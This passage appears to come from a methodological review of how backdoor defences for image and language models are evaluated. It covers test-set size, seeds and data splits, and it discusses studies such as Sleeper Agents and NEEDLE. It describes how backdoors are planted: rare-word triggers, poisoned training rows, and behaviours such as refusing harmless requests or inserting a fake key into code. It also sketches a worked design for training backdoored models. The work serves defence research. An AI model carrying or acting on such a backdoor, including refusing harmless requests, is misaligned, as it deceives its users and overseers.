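Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava do not state which images they used for each measure, but their BadNets figures fit an ASR computed on 420 images and an accuracy on triggered inputs computed on all 430. The figures for their harder attacks confirm this. ASRs of 99.76% and 80.48% correspond to 419 and 338 out of 420. In three of these attacks, the ASR was 100% and the accuracy on triggered inputs was 2.33%, which is 10 out of 430. The ten correct answers must be the target-class images, which the trigger pushes towards the right label. Computing both measures on the other 420 images would make them consistent.

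Even with the target class removed, the control models that Xu and colleagues accepted on CIFAR-10 had ASRs between 0.6% and 4.5%, although most had trained on ten poisoned images. A defence that leaves an ASR of 2% may therefore have removed the whole backdoor. The experimenter can check by measuring the control's ASR on the same triggered images.

### How much a small test set can show

The following figures for the 430 traffic-sign test images are calculations from the published numbers, not results that Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava report.

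Each image accounts for 0.23 points of accuracy. ConFoc raised clean accuracy on the BadNets network from 96.98% to 97.21%, which is an increase from 417 correct images to 418. This is no evidence of an improvement, but it is consistent with the more modest claim that healing did little harm.

An ASR of 0.00% means that none of the 420 images outside the target class received the target label. If the real rate is *p* and the images are independent, the probability of this is $(1-p)^{420}$. It falls to 5% when

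$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/420} \approx 0.7\%,$$

so the result is compatible with any ASR up to about 0.7% at the 95% level. For zero successes, a quick approximation is three divided by the number of images. Neural Cleanse's ASR of 3.33% with the smallest healing set corresponds to 14 images, and its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 5.5%.

The images aren't fully independent, because the official test set has 30 pictures of each sign and the smallest classes have only two or three signs. Ten pictures from such a class must include several of the same sign, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. Using all 12,630 official test images would have brought the limit for zero successes down to about 0.025%, at no cost except a little computing time. (An attacker who can try many times may care about the difference between 0.7% and 0.025%.)

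The test set for the face networks should have 800 images, 20 for each of 40 people, but published accuracies such as 97.79%, 92.45% and 83.72% can't come from 800 images. They match 751, 710 and 643 correct out of 768. Since 768 is six batches of 128, the evaluation program may have skipped an incomplete last batch. Losing 32 images hardly changes the result, but if the images were sorted by person, the missing ones would all have come from two people. Printing the number of scored images beside each result would catch this.

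Two defences tested on the same images can be compared more precisely image by image than by their totals. With the 6.66% healing set, ConFoc classified 11 more triggered signs correctly than plain retraining. If ConFoc was right on 11 signs that retraining got wrong, and never wrong on a sign that retraining got right, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand experiments. If the two disagreed on 31 signs, with ConFoc right on 21 and retraining right on 10, it would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so researchers should save each defence's answer for every test image.

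### Repeated splits and seeds

These calculations account for chance in the choice of test images, but not for differences between backdoored networks. A complete repetition changes the healing and trojaning sets, the network's initial weights, the order of the training batches and any random choices in the defence. Healing the same network three times on different samples takes less computation, but it measures only the variation due to the healing sample and the defence's random choices. For Xu and colleagues, a repetition means running the poisoning, the control and the defence again from the start.

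Some defences need far more runs than others. On BackdoorBench's BadNets networks, the 95% interval for the control's accuracy loss was 0.06 to 0.21 points for fine-tuning and 0.39 to 4.60 for ANP, both from eleven seeds. These intervals imply a standard deviation across runs of about 0.1 points for fine-tuning and 3.1 for ANP. One run is therefore nearly enough to measure the loss for fine-tuning, while five runs of ANP would leave an uncertainty of almost four points in either direction. Part of ANP's variation came from choosing the threshold by test ASR. With the rule that a defender could use, the standard deviation fell to about 2 points.

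Giving the backdoored network and its control the same seed doesn't remove this variation. The shared seed fixes the recipe and the order of the data, but the two networks still develop differently. Xu and colleagues found that pairing them by seed did not narrow the intervals.

If the healing images come from the official test set, each repetition should split that set afresh. The images used for scoring will still overlap heavily across runs, so the spread between runs will understate the uncertainty due to the test images. If the official test set stays whole, every run uses the same test images and the spread doesn't include that uncertainty at all. The experimenter should then also report a confidence interval based on the size of the test set.

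Repeating an experiment also creates new opportunities to select results by their test scores. Reporting the best of five seeds is the same mistake as reporting the best of five thresholds. Leaving out failed runs is more defensible when the question is how much a successful removal reduces accuracy. Xu and colleagues do this, but they print the number of successes beside each average, such as 8 of 11 for Neural Cleanse on BadNets. Without that number, a reader might take the average as the expected result of using the defence.

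Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-100 and a BadNets attack with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them, so a researcher who ran such a defence only once could have reported either a success or a failure.

They recommend reporting the mean with the standard deviation, the interquartile range and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient of variation suits clean accuracy better than ASR. A defence whose ASR varies between 0% and 1% can have a higher coefficient than one whose ASR varies between 40% and 60%, because its mean is close to zero. The mean can also mislead. If a defence leaves an ASR of 1% in eight runs and 95% in two, the mean is 19.8%, although none of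 the ten networks has an ASR near that value. With so few runs, a paper can list every ASR.

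## Splitting data for backdoors in language models

Experiments on language models use the same four kinds of data as experiments on images, but the sets are harder to keep apart. A language model is trained in stages: pretraining on general text, fine-tuning on instructions with answers, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of the model's answers. Most experimenters control only the fine-tuning, but *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme, says that an attacker can plant a backdoor at any of these stages.

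### What counts as separate

The makers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the models in most of these experiments, have not published their full pretraining data, so an experimenter can check a healing set only against the fine-tuning data. If the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, this check will find every clean original in the healing set. It can't show whether the healing texts were also in the pretraining data. If they were, they could be as familiar to the model as ordinary training images are to an image classifier. A clean control model built from the same pretrained model shares that familiarity, so the comparison between the two stays fair. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data instead, the check can also miss clean originals.

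Prompts often share a template. The example sentiment prompts in *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) put a film review after the words "Judge the Sentiment:". Two such prompts have different hashes, yet a model that has trained on one has learned most of what it needs to answer the other. Keeping all prompts that share a template in one set is like keeping all photographs of one traffic sign together. Some attacks also use each instruction twice. The benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (2024) fine-tunes models on the original instructions with both correct and altered answers, so the clean originals stay in the training data.

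The attacker's target is usually a behaviour, which is harder to score than a class. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests. They counted any answer containing a phrase such as "sorry" or "will not" as a successful attack. A model without a backdoor may also use these phrases, so they measured how often answers to untriggered prompts matched too. After their defence, one model with a different backdoor, whose target was a fixed insult, matched that target on 3% of both triggered and untriggered prompts, so there was no sign that the trigger still worked. A model with the refusal backdoor matched on 15.5% of triggered prompts and 0.5% of untriggered ones, so part of the backdoor remained.

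A refusal test should also exclude any prompt that the clean control refuses, just as image experiments exclude the target class. A test of a backdoor that inserts code should include only coding requests.

### The data in three removal studies

An early result shows why the relation between healing and test prompts matters. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave backdoored language models safety training on prompts without the trigger, and the backdoors still worked when the models were tested on prompts with the trigger. Later studies put either the attacker's trigger or the defender's own into the healing data. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) describes the cleanest separation of texts.

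| Study | Implanting | Healing | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouger and colleagues | Web texts from FineWeb-Edu, 1% poisoned for each backdoor | Different FineWeb-Edu texts, 1% with one known trigger and their original continuation | 1,000 unused FineWeb-Edu texts with a trigger added |
| Lin and colleagues, main tests | Film reviews from the SST2 dataset, some with a trigger | A clean subset of the training data, plus examples with the defender's own triggers | Reviews with the attacker's trigger |
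| Kim and colleagues, insult and refusal | 500 poisoned Alpaca instructions, plus clean examples | 100 harmless prompts, with and without the known trigger | 200 triggered prompts from BackdoorLLM's test split |
| Kim and colleagues, code | 800 poisoned and 1,200 clean examples | 100 other coding prompts, with and without the known trigger | 200 further coding prompts with the trigger |

Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, and the behaviours included switching to French, writing in capitals and printing "MY NAME IS BOB". To poison a text, they cut it after 25 to 50 words, inserted the trigger and replaced the rest with the target behaviour. To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into new texts in the same way but kept the original continuation. They then measured the attack success rate of all eight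 backdoors.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed letter case also suppressed the French backdoor. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost intact. A control run on clean texts alone had no effect on any of the eight backdoors. According to the published settings, that run covered about 84 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in 20 large updates. Even a very large healing set may therefore have little effect if it lacks the trigger and the updates are few.

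Lin and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger. The defender first plants two backdoors, both of which make the model give the harmless answer "What can I say", and trains the model to represent the two triggers similarly. Lin and colleagues found that the model tends to represent the attacker's trigger similarly too, and to respond to it with the same answer. The defender then fine-tunes the model to give correct answers to prompts containing the planted triggers.

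Across three models and three attacker triggers, the average attack success rate fell from about 97% to 4.4%. After fine-tuning on clean data, the average rates for the three models were 41%, 90% and 90%. Lin and colleagues do not state whether the clean subset contained the original versions of the reviews the attacker poisoned, so some of the healing data may also have been used to build the attack.

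Two of their additional tests probably reused the attacker's prompts. In the first, the attacker poisoned 5% of AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. All four reported percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 520, which suggests the test covered the entire collection, including the 26 poisoned requests. The second test had 26 poisoned training examples, and nearly every reported ASR is a multiple of 1/26, so the test set may have consisted of those same examples. If so, the results show whether the model still gives answers it was trained on, but are only weak evidence of how it responds to new prompts.

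Kim and colleagues assume the defender has already found the trigger. Their method, NEEDLE, compares the model's average internal activations with and without the trigger and treats the difference as the direction of the backdoor. It then edits the weights so the chosen layers can no longer write along that direction, while protecting four directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. The mean attack success rate over six attacks fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on a Gemma model and from 99.1% to 5.0% on a Qwen model.

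For the code backdoor, which inserts a fake password-like key, they excluded the attack and test prompts from the healing data. They describe no such exclusion for the other two behaviours. If they drew the 100 healing prompts at random from Alpaca's 51,699 instructions, only about one would be the clean original of a poisoned prompt. If the poisoning and healing programs both took the first rows of the file, all 100 could be clean originals of poisoned prompts. They took the coding prompts from *Sleeper Agents* and deleted the year phrases that had served as triggers there. Anyone who reuses prompts from an older backdoor experiment should also delete its triggers, because they may otherwise end up in the healing set.

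The choice of healing data may also have determined the outcome of the comparison with overwrite fine-tuning, a rival defence that trains the model on ordinary instructions containing the real trigger but paired with correct answers. The ASRs below cover two models and two triggers for each behaviour. Those for overwrite fine-tuning are calculated from the differences that Kim and colleagues report.

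| Behaviour | NEEDLE | Overwrite fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed insult | 0.5% to 3.0% | 0% to 1.0% |
| Refusal | 0% to 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Fake key in code | 0% | 84.0% to 91.5% |

Overwrite fine-tuning did slightly better than NEEDLE on insults and much better on refusals, but failed on code. It used the same 100 Alpaca instructions against every backdoor, while NEEDLE used coding prompts against the code backdoor. That backdoor activates only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. General instructions with the trigger would rarely activate it, so the training had little to correct. Unsuitable data can't be the whole explanation, because at least one other defence trained on Alpaca removed the code backdoor from Gemma. A fair comparison would still give both methods the same coding prompts.

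### Separate triggers and behaviours

Developers of a defence try ideas on a backdoored model and keep what works. If the final test uses the same trigger, the result partly reflects that selection, even when every test prompt is new. For a defence against unknown backdoors, developers should therefore also split the triggers and behaviours, using some to develop the defence and others to test it.

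Lin and colleagues first observed the merging of triggers in a Qwen model whose trigger was a phrase giving the current year as 2024. They used the same phrase in their main tests, where the defence reduced its ASR to 0% on two models and 9.2% on the third. They later added a different kind of trigger, a grammatical pattern in which the request begins with an adverb, and the defence left its ASR at 23%. The task had also changed, from film reviews to harmful requests, so the trigger may not explain the whole gap. But 23% is probably a better guide to an unfamiliar attack than the 4.4% average.

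Bouger and colleagues built this split into their experiments. They used one trigger in each removal run and tested whether the effect spread to the other seven backdoors. The spread depended strongly on the backdoors' behaviour. Removing backdoors of other kinds hardly affected the two that printed a fixed sentence. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing a lowercase backdoor planted after pretraining also weakened the French and German backdoors planted during pretraining.

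They propose that developers plant and remove their own backdoors as a kind of vaccination. The evidence for this is still limited because all eight triggers consisted of three rare words, and they acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore triggers of that form. They also found that removal spread to a second backdoor when it changed the model's activations in much the same way as removing that backdoor directly would have. Checking for this similarity requires the second trigger, so a defender can't use it to find out whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

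Healing and testing with the same trigger on different prompts is the right design for a defender who has found the trigger, and Kim and colleagues state that they assume such a defender. They did do some development on the refusal behaviour they tested, since they changed how NEEDLE estimates the backdoor direction for that attack. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes the search for the trigger in the defence. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Using the trigger it had found and 512 clean prompts without answers, the defence lowered the mean ASR from 95% to 1%. That result applies to a defender who starts without the trigger, provided the search succeeds.

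### One instruction dataset, divided twice

Suppose an experimenter has 12,000 instructions with answers, 200 from each of 60 templates. Forty templates are general, such as "Summarise this article", and 20 ask for code. The experimenter first assigns each whole template to one set.

| Set | General templates | Coding templates | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack training | 24 | 12 | 7,200 |
| Healing | 4 | 2 | 1,200 |
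| Choosing settings | 4 | 2 | 1,200 |
| Test | 8 | 4 | 2,400 |

A random split by row would instead put about 120 rows from each template in the attack training data, 20 in the healing set, 20 in the set for choosing settings and 40 in the test set.

The experimenter then trains five backdoored models on the attack training rows, each with one backdoor.

| Model | Trigger | Behaviour | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
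| 1 | A rare word | Refusal | Choosing settings |
| 2 | A sentence with a date | Refusal | Choosing settings |
| 3 | Another rare word | Refusal | Test with a new trigger of a familiar form |
| 4 | A grammatical pattern | Refusal | Test with a new form of trigger |
| 5 | A third rare word | Fake key in code | Test with a new behaviour |

For a refusal backdoor, the attacker copies 400 general rows, adds the trigger and replaces the answers with refusals. The model trains on 7,600 rows, with a poisoning rate of 5.3%. For the code backdoor, the attacker copies 400 coding rows and adds the trigger and the key. The attacker also copies 400 general rows and adds the trigger but keeps their ordinary answers, so that the model learns to insert the key only into code. The model trains on 8,000 rows, with a poisoning rate of 5%.

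The experimenter chooses the defence's settings on models 1 and 2, then runs the defence once on each of the others without changing them. If it works on model 3 and fails on model 4, it probably depends on the form of the trigger. If it works on model 3 and fails on model 5, the behaviour is the more likely cause. Before healing model 4, the experimenter should remove any healing prompt that follows the grammatical pattern, because training on its correct answer would train the model against the real trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could do that only by luck.

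For a defender who still has the fine-tuning data, the healing rows should come from the attack training templates instead.

Splitting by template leaves fewer independent test cases than the number of rows suggests. With *n* prompts, *m* from each template, and a correlation ρ between results within a template, the standard error of the ASR is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)},$$

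where *p* is the ASR. For model 5, *n* is 800 and *m* is 200. At an ASR of 10%, the standard error is 1.1 points if the prompts are independent and 4.8 points if ρ is 0.1. More templates with fewer rows each would reduce it, and the experimenter should report the ASR for each template.

### From 250 to 4,000 clean examples

With more healing data, fine-pruning did much less damage to image models. Xu and colleagues found no such trend in their smaller sweep on Qwen, which they ran after correcting the overlap between attack and healing data. The table shows how many points the backdoored model and its clean control each lost on MMLU after 250 updates. Both started at about 71%.

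| Healing examples | Lost by the control | Lost by the backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 13.4 | 9.6 | −3.8 |
| 500 | 14.0 | 16.7 | +2.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 7.6 | +0.1 |
| 2,000 | 9.6 | 6.9 | −2.7 |
| 4,000 | 14.4 | 13.6 | −0.8 |

The backdoor was gone in all five cases, so the sweep can't show how little data is enough to remove it. The control lost the least accuracy with 1,000 examples and the most with 4,000. Xu and colleagues report this as a negative result and conclude that the sweep measured instability between runs instead of the effect of the amount of data. In the backdoored model's runs with 500 and 4,000 examples, the training loss briefly jumped to 5.9 and 9.4, while in the other eight runs it never exceeded 2.8. The backdoored model also lost the most accuracy in those two runs.

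The last two rows may describe training on the same number of different examples. If each update used eight examples, as in the main fine-tuning experiments, 250 updates would have covered only 2,000 examples, which is eight passes through the smallest healing set but only half of the largest. Even so, the control lost 9.6 points in one of those rows and 14.4 in the other.

The control's five losses have a standard deviation of about 3 points. If all of that variation is between runs, detecting a two-point difference between two budgets with 80% probability would take about 37 runs per budget.
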